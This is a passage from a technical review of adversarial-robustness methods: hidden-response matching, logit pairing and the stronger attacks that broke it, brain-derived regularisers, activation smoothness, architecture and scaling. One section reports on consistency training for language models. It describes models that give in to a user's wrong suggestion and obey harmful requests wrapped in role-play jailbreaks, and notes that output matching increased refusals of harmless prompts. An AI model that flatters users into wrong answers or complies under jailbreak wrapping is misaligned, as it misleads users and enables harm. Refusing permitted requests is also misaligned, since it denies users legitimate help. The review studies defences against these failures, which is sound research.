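MeanSparse may have made the networks slightly less robust, since they end up 0.61 and 0.41 points below the originals, but a new attack could lower the originals' scores by more than that. On CIFAR-100, an additional attack called MALT had already been tried on the original and lowered its score by only 0.01 points. Either way, the results show that the AutoAttack scores are not evidence that the operator adds robustness on these two datasets.

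There seems to be no published BPDA result for ImageNet, where the reported gain was largest, at 2.56 points. The first version of MeanSparse raised the same starting figure of 59.56% by only 0.08 points, so the size of the gain evidently depends on how the developers apply the operator. Given the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results, the ImageNet gain needs to be tested with BPDA before anyone relies on it. MeanSparse illustrates why Carlini and colleagues consider it of very limited use to test a defence against attacks that ignore its details.

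Even so, the robustness of MeanSparse networks has not collapsed as that of k-winners-take-all networks did. The main reason is probably that the network learned to resist PGD before the operator was added, while its gradients were still informative. The operator then changed each value by at most $\alpha\sigma$. With k-winners-take-all, the jumps were present throughout training and could be as large as the winning responses. The remaining robustness of the MeanSparse networks therefore most likely predates the operator.

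This difference is fairly reliable for the attacks tried so far, but the 73.10% is only an upper bound. Later layers can magnify the small jumps that the operator introduces, and an attack that averages over many altered copies, as Tramèr and colleagues' did, might find more mistakes than BPDA. A fall to near zero would still be surprising, because the modified network behaves very much like one that has withstood AutoAttack without a masking operator.

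## Keeping hidden responses the same on clean and perturbed inputs

Flat regions and jumps in the activation function mostly made attacks fail without making networks less sensitive. Response matching leaves the activation function alone. During training, the program runs the network on an image $x$ and on a perturbed copy $x'$, then adds a penalty for any difference between the two sets of hidden responses:

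$$L + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h^{(\ell)}(x')-h^{(\ell)}(x)\big\rVert$$

The sum covers whichever layers the experimenter chooses, and $x'$ is usually an adversarial example.

Response matching penalises the change in the hidden responses themselves, whereas derivative penalties use only the slope at $x$. For the earlier sigmoid unit with a weight of 10, response matching would penalise the whole fall of 0.493, not just the 0.033 predicted from the slope.

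Comparing a unit's responses to clean and perturbed inputs tests only the direction of that perturbation, whereas the Jacobian covers every direction at once. If a unit computes $x_1-x_2$, raising both inputs by 0.1 leaves its response unchanged and incurs no penalty, but raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the response by 0.2. Most versions of the comparison method therefore search for a damaging perturbation first, which takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

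In a ReLU network, training can also shrink the penalty without making the network less sensitive, by scaling down one layer's responses and scaling up the next layer's weights. The same rescaling can keep responses under a cap without reducing sensitivity.

### Perturbing the hidden layers themselves

An older approach perturbs the hidden responses directly and trains the later layers to classify correctly despite the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues got their best regularisation this way, in a sigmoid network. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it usually worked worse than perturbing the input when hidden responses had no upper limit, because the responses grew very large. A perturbation of 0.25 is 25% of a response of 1 but only 2.5% of a response of 10. Response matching has the opposite problem, because smaller responses reduce its penalty.

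Rotating the vector of responses by a small angle avoids the problem, since the size of the change then grows with the responses. Goodfellow and colleagues could train networks with these rotations, but the rotations regularised far less than ordinary perturbations of the input. Perturbing the final hidden layer caused underfitting. The single layer after it cannot represent the complicated functions that might resist the perturbation.

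Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, made the approach efficient enough for very deep networks. Ordinary training already computes the gradient of the loss at every layer. They stored the sign of this gradient for one batch of images and added a small multiple of it to the same layer's responses for the next batch, which required no extra passes through the network.

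Gradients from one set of images can reduce a network's accuracy on another. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, perturbing every layer with the previous image's gradients cut accuracy from 92.4% to 14.2%, while FGSM at the same nominal strength cut it only to 33.9%. Using the previous image's gradient at the input alone made almost no difference.

The main benefit was higher clean accuracy. It rose from 68.2% to 71.4% for a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, and from 56.1% to 59.2% for AlexNet on ImageNet. The effect on robustness depended on the budget, as these CIFAR-10 accuracies under FGSM show:

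| Training | Clean | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.06 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 41.2% | 34.7% |
| FGSM perturbations of the input | 88.7% | 86.4% | 81.4% | 77.1% |
| Perturbations of hidden layers | 91.2% | 88.0% | 79.1% | 68.4% |

Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa examined the Jacobian of a small network to explain these results. Training on FGSM examples had strongly reduced its stretch in every direction. Hidden-layer perturbations had reduced it mainly in the directions where it was already small, so the network stayed sensitive to the larger variations that help it tell classes apart. An attacker can also use those variations, which would explain the weaker results at large perturbation budgets. The experiments measured robustness only against FGSM, so the table may overstate it for both methods.

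### Matching the output scores

Adversarial logit pairing matches responses only at the last layer, using the logits, which are the output scores before the softmax. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalised the difference between the logits for a clean image and those for its adversarial copy. Adversarial training teaches the network that the two images belong to the same class, but not that they resemble each other more than they resemble other members of the class. Kannan and colleagues hoped that adding this information would lead to better hidden representations.

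Their main result was on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. Pairing reached 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The attacks took at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning they aimed for one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the attack for longer on a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned the attacker's chosen wrong class to 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. The adversarial examples still existed, but pairing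 had sometimes made the loss surface bumpier near the images, so gradient descent needed more steps to reach them.

Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released. The re-test therefore does not directly refute the 27.9%, but it shows that testing with an attack of ten or twenty steps can badly overstate the robustness of a network trained this way.

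Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that need much less computation and use no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two random training images, which usually belong to different classes. They included it as a control experiment and were surprised when it seemed to make networks robust. They suspected that it worked by making the logits smaller, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. This explanation gave reason to doubt the robustness, since shrinking all the logits by the same factor removes no adversarial examples.

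In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three methods on three datasets. They tried many step sizes and numbers of steps for PGD, then restarted it from up to 10,000 random points per image. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, this cut accuracy from 62.4% to 4.1% with clean pairing and from 70.6% to 5.0% with squeezing. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.0% and 1.7%, respectively. An attack that estimates gradients from random changes to the image, instead of using the network's own gradients, left accuracy at 44.8% and 54.1% on MNIST, so it would not have shown how far accuracy could fall.

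Adversarial logit pairing did better, but its benefit depended on the adversarial training used with it. The table shows accuracy under the strongest PGD attack. "Mixed" training uses equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, as Kannan and colleagues recommended. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were targeted.

| Dataset | Mixed | Mixed, with pairing | Adversarial only | Adversarial only, with pairing |
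|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.2% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9.4% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing helped on every dataset when half the training images were clean, but did not help when all of them were adversarial. The pairing term may help mixed training by giving adversarial images more weight, which fully adversarial training already does. On Tiny ImageNet, dropping the clean images raised robust accuracy more than adding the pairing term did. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images per dataset, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. They also could not rule out that the remaining gains came from a distorted loss surface.

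### Steadying the most sensitive units

Matching can also take place inside the network. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, first measured which hidden units an attack disturbs most. In a convolutional network they treated each channel as one unit $F$, and defined its sensitivity over $N$ pairs of clean and adversarial images as

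$$\sigma(F)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert F(x_i)-F(x_i')\big\rVert_1$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the channel. A channel with four values that change by 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0 on one pair, for instance, has a sensitivity of 0.1 on that pair.

They also divided each change by the size of the clean response, to track a perturbation from layer to layer. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD with a budget of one brightness level changed the responses of the tenth convolutional layer by 47% on average and those of the thirteenth by 108%. In an adversarially trained network, the changes were 6% and 11%. So adversarial training steadies the hidden units, although it penalises only wrong answers. The correlation does not prove that steadier units cause the robustness, since a network that keeps its answers under attack might have steadier late layers anyway.

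Simply silencing the units that attacks disturb most would harm the classifier, because they are also among the units it relies on most. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the responses of the most sensitive tenth of units by a factor below 1. At 0.95, the network was somewhat more robust than when they did the same to other units, and clean accuracy was similar. At about 0.7, the network could no longer classify clean images, while suppressing the same number of less sensitive units did little harm.

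Their training method therefore keeps these units active and penalises only the change in their responses. It adds this penalty to adversarial training and applies it to the most sensitive 10% of units in each of the last six convolutional layers. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
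| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| With logit pairing | 84.4% | 36.5% |
| With all units matched | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| With a random tenth matched | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| With the most sensitive tenth matched | 86.0% | 39.6% |

Matching the sensitive units raised accuracy by 2.2 points under attack and 0.9 on clean images. On 200 ImageNet classes, robust accuracy rose from 11.4% to 13.0%. The choice of units seems to matter, because matching every unit added only half a point and matching random ones made the network worse.

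These gains may not be real. Two attacks that do not use the network's gradients were less successful than PGD, as expected if the gradients were not masked, but the squeezed networks had passed a similar check before Mosbach and colleagues broke them with thousands of restarts. Zhang and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and kept the one that gave the most robust network, which gives their method an advantage over a baseline without such tuning. MeanSparse's gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar in size, and they disappeared when the attack used better gradients.

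### Targets from animal brains

All these methods take their target from the network itself. Some researchers have tried taking it from the brain instead, because people and animals cope well with noisy images. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed 5,100 greyscale photographs to awake mice and recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex.

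A network's hidden units do not correspond one to one with a mouse's neurons, so Li and colleagues matched similarities between images. For each image, they subtracted the average response from the vector of neural responses and scaled the result to length 1. The similarity $S_{ij}$ of images $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their two vectors, which is 1 if the neurons respond in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. While the network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images in greyscale, it also had to reproduce the mouse's similarities in one or more of five hidden layers:

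$$\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{network}})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S_{ij}^{\text{mouse}})\big]^2$$

The scaling prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by shrinking its responses. Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so the similarities came from a model that predicts each neuron's response to an image. Using raw recordings instead improved robustness to noise much less.

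With the heaviest random noise, the regularised network classified about 50% of images correctly and the ordinary one about 20%. The adversarial results were much weaker. Li and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each network and took the median over 1,000 images:

| Target for the similarities | Median $\ell_\infty$ perturbation | Median $\ell_2$ perturbation |
|---|---|---|
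| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Features of another trained network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data raised the required $\ell_\infty$ perturbation by 36%. Shuffled data, which lack information about which images look alike to a mouse, still raised it by 20%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on that information. Even with the mouse data, the required perturbation was only 0.0034, which is less than one brightness level, compared with 0.029, or about seven levels, for an adversarially trained network.

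Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, copied a statistical property of the mouse cortex instead of its responses to particular images. Earlier recordings from about 10,000 neurons had shown that if one finds the direction in which responses vary most across images, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that, and so on, the variance in the $n$th direction is roughly proportional to $1/n$. A theory from the same recordings suggests that copying this property might help because, if the variance falls off too slowly, fine details take up so much of the response that nearby images can produce very different responses.

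Nassar and colleagues penalised departures from this pattern from the tenth direction onwards. If the variance in the tenth direction is 1, the target is 0.5 for the twentieth and 0.1 for the hundredth. With $r$ as the ratio of actual to target variance, each direction contributes

$$(r-1)^2+\max(0,\,r-1)$$

so a variance 50% above target costs 0.75 and one 50% below costs 0.25, before the overall weighting.

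On MNIST, the only dataset tested, the penalty made networks more robust to FGSM and 40-step PGD than ordinary training did. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, penalising all three improved robustness, but penalising only the last had no effect. Forcing the second hidden layer to have equal variance in every direction made the network less robust, and imposing the $1/n$ pattern on the last layer did not restore the lost robustness.

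However, networks trained with a simpler penalty on the input gradient of the loss, which Nassar and colleagues call Jacobian regularisation, were more robust to both attacks. Their hidden responses did not follow the $1/n$ pattern, so the pattern is not necessary for robustness. The mouse-inspired penalty did better only for convolutional networks on images with random noise.

Both projects assume that the brain's responses are robust enough to be worth copying. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested this by attacking the neurons of a monkey. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Nobody can compute the gradient of a real neuron, so they attacked a stand-in:

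1. They fitted a neural network to predict each site's response to an image.
2. They ran PGD on this model to find small changes that should move the response as far as possible.
3. They showed the monkey the original and altered images, recorded the responses, and refitted the model with them.

They repeated the cycle over six days. To compare neurons with artificial units, they divided each site's largest change in response by the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary images, and did the same for units in the last hidden layer of several ImageNet classifiers.

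The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison favours the neurons, because the attack on them relied on an imperfect model while the attack on the networks used exact gradients. As the model improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold, and a better model might increase it further. Perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of 10 made the neurons respond more strongly to images from their least preferred categories than they normally did to their most preferred ones.

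The results weaken the case for using individual neurons as a target for networks that are already adversarially trained. They do not show that a monkey would misjudge the altered images, because each attack targeted a single site and an animal's perception depends on many neurons, whose changes may cancel out.

### Matching activations in language models

Response matching can be used in language models, where the perturbation is extra text in the prompt. A model that answers a question correctly may switch to a wrong answer if the user mentions preferring it, which is called sycophancy. A model may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the user puts the same request inside a role-play, which is a kind of jailbreak. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to treat a prompt with such added text like the same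 prompt without it.

Their method, activation consistency training, matches the residual stream. This is the vector of numbers that a language model keeps for each token (a word or part of a word) and that every layer reads and adds to. With $h_{t,\ell}$ as this vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\lVert h_{t,\ell}(\text{wrapped prompt})-h^{0}_{t,\ell}(\text{plain prompt})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

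where $h^0$ comes from the model as it was before this training. Because the target never changes, the model cannot reduce the loss by shrinking all its activations. The two prompts usually differ in length, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Training on every position made the model's behaviour unstable.

Researchers first tested whether perfectly matching the activations would help. While Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, read a wrapped prompt, they replaced its activations with those from the plain prompt. This raised the share of questions on which it resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations after only one layer raised it to 65%. Training the model to match the activations raised it to 64.0%, less than half of the full gain.

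The rival method, bias-augmented consistency training, matches outputs. It records the model's response to the plain prompt and trains the model to produce the same text when given the wrapped prompt. Each cell below gives the percentage without consistency training, then with activation matching, then with output matching. The last two columns use the ClearHarm and WildJailbreak test sets.

| Model | Resists the user's wrong answer | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
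|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 100.0 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 100.0 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

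The two methods are about equally good against sycophancy, but output matching is far better against jailbreaks. This may be partly because hidden responses are matched only on the final tokens that both prompts share, which leaves little to match when a jailbreak adds text at the end. Output matching also made the models refuse more harmless requests, most of all Gemini 2.5 Flash. These refusals were measured on only 105 prompts, chosen because they look like harmful ones, so the results exaggerate how often ordinary users would notice the extra refusals.

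Irpan and colleagues had expected activation matching either to prove too difficult or to work much better than output matching, but neither happened. Combining the two methods did not reduce successful jailbreaks further. Averaged over two test sets, jailbreaks succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash trained with both methods, compared with 5.7% after output matching alone.

Consistency is useful only if the model responds well to the plain prompt, so for the jailbreak experiments Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly. Their tests included kinds of jailbreak absent from training, but they did not search for new jailbreaks that worked on the trained models, as an adaptive attacker would. The history of logit pairing is a reason to run such a test.

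When Gemma 3 4B was trained to resist users' wrong suggestions, output matching pushed the activations for plain and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the model's answers became more consistent. Activation matching brought the activations together but hardly improved the loss that output matching minimises. A model can therefore give consistent answers without consistent hidden responses, at least for this kind of perturbation.

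## How much network shape and activation smoothness matter under adversarial training

Adversarial training steadies hidden responses without penalising them directly, and many of the methods that still look useful build on it. How much a network's design adds to such training depends on the dataset. Gu and Rigazio concluded in 2014 that vulnerability to adversarial examples has more to do with the training procedure and objective than with topology, the way a network's units are arranged and connected. Their evidence was that their attack needed similar amounts of distortion to fool four small MNIST networks. Later work on CIFAR-10 largely supports their conclusion. Design makes more difference on ImageNet, and a good part of that difference comes from replacing the ReLU with a smoother function.

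### Denoising the hidden responses

A perturbation that is barely visible in an image can produce strong hidden responses in parts of the picture that contain nothing relevant. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, tried to remove this noise inside the network. They added four denoising blocks to a residual network (ResNet). In the best version, a block works as follows:

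1. It replaces the responses $x_i$ at each position in the image with a weighted average over all positions, $y_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$. The function $f$ measures how similar two positions are, and $C$ makes the weights add up to 1.
2. A small trained layer mixes the channels of the result.
3. The block adds this to its original input.

Averaging cancels noise that varies from place to place, but it also blurs useful detail. Adding the original input preserves the detail, and the trained layer learns to balance the two. The weighted average is mathematically the same as self-attention in transformers.

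Xie and colleagues trained their networks against 30-step PGD with a budget of 16/255 and tested them with the same kind of targeted attack that Kannan and colleagues had used for logit pairing.

| Network | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|
| Inception-v3, logit pairing | 27.9% |
| ResNet-101, adversarial training | 49.7% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 52.5% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training and denoising blocks | 55.7% |

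The denoising blocks added 3.2 points of accuracy. The other 24.6 points of the improvement over logit pairing came from a better implementation of adversarial training and a different base network, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. Blocks that used a plain local average also helped, so the benefit did not depend on attention. When the attack ran for 2,000 steps instead of ten, the denoising network's accuracy fell to 42.6%.

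### Why a kink weakens adversarial training

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that ReLUs weaken adversarial training because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the pre-activation passes zero. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to find a perturbation and then to update the weights, and the jump can harm both steps.

Suppose a unit has a pre-activation of −0.02 and a perturbation could raise it by 0.5. The ReLU's response would rise from 0 to 0.48, but its slope at the starting point is 0, so the attack ignores the unit. A smooth approximation to the ReLU is the softplus function,

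$$f_\alpha(a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\big(1+e^{\alpha a}\big)$$

whose slope is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha a})$. With $\alpha=10$, the slope at −0.02 is 0.45, which tells the attack that raising the pre-activation will have an effect.

To isolate the role of the gradient, Xie and colleagues kept the ReLU for computing responses and used the softplus slope only when computing gradients. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against one-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, then tested it against 200-step PGD.

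| Use of the softplus slope in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| To find perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| To update the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks classify images with ordinary ReLUs, so the differences come entirely from training. Replacing the ReLU altogether with softplus raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. SiLU, $a\,\sigma(a)$, was the best function tried, with 42.3% robust and 69.7% clean accuracy.

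Extra computation did not make up for ReLU's kink at zero. Adding a second PGD step during training raised the ReLU network's robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points. A ReLU network three times as deep reached 39.4%, still below the SiLU network.

Unlike ReLU, SiLU and softplus also respond to negative pre-activations, so smoothness might not be the cause. Xie and colleagues therefore built a smooth function that outputs 0 for negative pre-activations, and it reached 40.3%. They also tested ELU, which is smooth only when a constant in its formula equals 1. Raising the constant to 2 introduced a kink and lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points. When they rewrote the formula to stay smooth, the same increase lowered it by only 0.5 points.

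The SiLU network shows little sign of gradient masking. Its accuracy levelled off as the attack took more steps, at 42.7% after 50 steps and 42.3% after 200, and an attack with a budget of 16/255 defeated it completely. Smoothness also helped a ResNet-50 trained with Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient penalty, which uses no adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, softplus improved on the ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU, which are also smooth, did significantly worse, so smoothness alone is evidently not enough to improve robustness. SiLU and ELU also made more mistakes on the training images, so the problem was not just poor generalisation.

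### How sharply the function bends

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed that how sharply the activation function bends explains much of this variation. They measured sharpness by the largest absolute value of the function's second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU and effectively infinite for the ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero.

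They needed functions with adjustable curvature, so they started with softplus. Multiplying its derivative by $a$ gives $a/(1+e^{-\alpha a})$, which is SiLU when $\alpha=1$. Repeating the operation gives a third function. The largest second derivatives are $\alpha/4$, $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$, so setting $\alpha$ to 28, 14 and 7 respectively produces three different shapes with the same maximum second derivative of 7.

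Yu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each function at every whole-number $\alpha$ from 1 to 50. The three curves of accuracy under AutoAttack were clearly different when plotted against $\alpha$. When plotted against the largest second derivative, they almost coincided at values below 15, and all three peaked between 4 and 10. The best range was the same on CIFAR-100, in a larger network, and with two other kinds of adversarial training. The table compares their best network with others they trained in the same way.

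| Activation function | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Adjustable SiLU ($\alpha=14$) | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The best function beat the ReLU by 3.4 points under attack and 2.0 on clean images. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so the exact limits of the range are uncertain. The advantage over the ReLU is more credible, because all three functions reached about 54.5% or more at a maximum of 7.

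Their explanation is that a function with too little bend is nearly linear, which limits what the network can learn, while too much bend makes the loss change more sharply as the weights change. Sharp losses often go with poor generalisation. They measured the second derivatives of the loss with respect to individual weights, and these were smallest when the activation function's maximum was between 4 and 10. But they measured ordinarily trained networks, so the link to robustness is indirect.

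There is also a problem with treating 4 to 10 as a property of the activation function alone. All three functions satisfy

$$f_\alpha(a) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,f_1(\alpha a)$$

Multiplying each unit's weights and bias by $\alpha$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$, therefore turns a network built with $f_\alpha$ into one built with $f_1$ that gives the same output for every image. Changing $\alpha$ affects where training starts and how it proceeds, but not what the network can represent. So the best range of $\alpha$ should depend on the typical size of the pre-activations, which varies with the starting weights, the normalisation layers and the weight decay.

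Other results suggest that the range is not universal. The softplus function that Xie and colleagues used on ImageNet has a maximum second derivative of 2.5, closer to the recommended range than SiLU's 0.5, yet SiLU was 3.6 points more robust. In the table above, ELU and GELU have similar maximum second derivatives, but their robust accuracies differ by 8.6 points. The overall shape of the function must matter too.

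### Depth, width and the design of blocks

Researchers had disagreed about whether deeper or wider networks are more robust, partly because most experimented only on CIFAR-10. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) searched for design rules on ImageNet and then checked them on smaller datasets. A residual network consists of several stages, each made of similar blocks. For each stage except the last, they divided the width (number of channels) by the depth (number of blocks), then averaged the ratios.

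The first three stages of a ResNet-50 have 3, 4 and 6 blocks, with widths of 64, 128 and 256, so its average ratio of width to depth is 32. Peng and colleagues adversarially trained many networks with random depths and widths and found that the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Their redesigned ResNet-50 has nearly the same number of parameters as the original but is deeper and narrower, with 5, 8 and 13 blocks, widths of 36, 72 and 140, and a ratio of about 9.

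They then made the first layers shrink the image less abruptly, added a squeeze-and-excitation unit to each block, and replaced ReLU with SiLU. A squeeze-and-excitation unit averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through a small network, and scales each channel by the corresponding output. The table shows the cumulative effect on ImageNet, using a fast form of adversarial training and ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255.

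| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% | – |
| With new depths and widths | 57.85% | 33.87% | 3.28 |
| With new first layers | 58.00% | 34.90% | 1.03 |
| With squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22% | 36.43% | 1.53 |
| With SiLU | 62.02% | 39.65% | 3.22 |

SiLU contributed more than a third of the total gain, about as much as the new depths and widths. These differences are unlikely to be noise, since Peng and colleagues trained each network three times and the standard deviations in robust accuracy were at most 0.3 points.

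With full adversarial training, the redesign raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%. An unmodified wide residual network with 127 million parameters, almost five times as many, reached 42.00%. This is the best evidence here that topology matters, because the training method stayed the same while the design changed.

Some of the earlier disagreements seem to come from small details. A previous study found that squeeze-and-excitation made networks less robust on CIFAR-10. The small network inside its unit compressed the channel averages by a factor of 16. Peng and colleagues, who used a factor of 4, found that robustness fell as the factor rose. But in their tests, the unit became worse than no unit only at factors above 32, so the difference in compression does not fully explain the earlier result.

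Many attention networks begin by cutting the image into separate patches, which also complicates comparisons with convolutional networks. When Peng and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 such a first layer, with patches of four by four pixels, it reached 31.68% accuracy under PGD, compared with 33.08% for their convolutional alternative. Letting the patches overlap as much as possible raised the patch version's accuracy to 33.20%. The patch layer, rather than attention, could therefore explain part of any difference between the two kinds of network.

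A more specialised design change uses Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction, much as some cells in the visual cortex do. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to three of a network's early convolutional layers with Gabor layers. Each filter comes from a formula with a few trainable numbers, so its weights cannot all vary independently during training.

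They also derived a bound on a filter's Lipschitz constant and designed a penalty from it. They report gains of almost 18 points on some networks for perturbations of up to 8/255, and say that adversarial training improves robustness further. However, the bound omits a trainable factor that multiplies each filter, so training can reduce the penalty and then restore the filter's sensitivity by enlarging this factor.

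### Separating design from data and compute

The gains from better design look modest on CIFAR-10 once there is plenty of training data. Peng and colleagues compared a wide residual network with their redesigned version, RaWideResNet, training both with varying numbers of images from a diffusion model. Both networks have about 267 million parameters. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack.

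| Training data | Wide residual network | RaWideResNet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| With 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| With 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

Changing the training raised the original network's accuracy by 20.5 points, while redesigning it never added more than two. The training method changed along with the data, so not all of the 20.5 points came from data. The final gain of 0.38 points is 38 of the 10,000 test images. In a much smaller network trained with a million generated images, the redesign added 3.45 points, so design may matter more when a network has less capacity. The ImageNet networks were trained without generated images, and their gains might also shrink with more data.

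Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effects of size and data more systematically. They adversarially trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images, a mixture of the losses with and without an attack:

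$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Better images reduce both $B$ and $E$.

They used a related method to estimate how network size and the number of images should grow with available computation. With high-quality images, a hundredfold increase in computation should go towards a network about 13 times as large and about 7 times as many images. With the poorest images, the network should be about 29 times as large, with only 3.5 times as many images.

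Earlier researchers had often chosen inefficient combinations. With the same computation as the previous record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network a third of the size that was one percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack. With more computation and 300 million generated images, they reached 74%, three points above the redesigned network of Peng and colleagues. Their architecture was the usual wide residual network, except that it used SiLU.

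Their formula predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90%, however good the data. They estimate that even with unlimited perfect data, reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong, but it suggests that much further progress will require better training methods or architectures.

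The limit may partly reflect the test itself. In a small study, people also correctly classified only about 90% of images altered by AutoAttack, because the rest no longer looked like their original class. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are nearly seven times the perturbation budget apart, but both results can hold, since an attack can make a blurry horse unrecognisable without turning it into another image in the dataset.

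### Comparing distances in the final layer

Researchers have also tried changing the final layer. It usually gives each class $i$ the score $w_i\cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ holds the responses of the last hidden layer. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, considers scoring each class by $-\lVert h-c_i\rVert$ instead, where the prototype $c_i$ is a typical response for that class.

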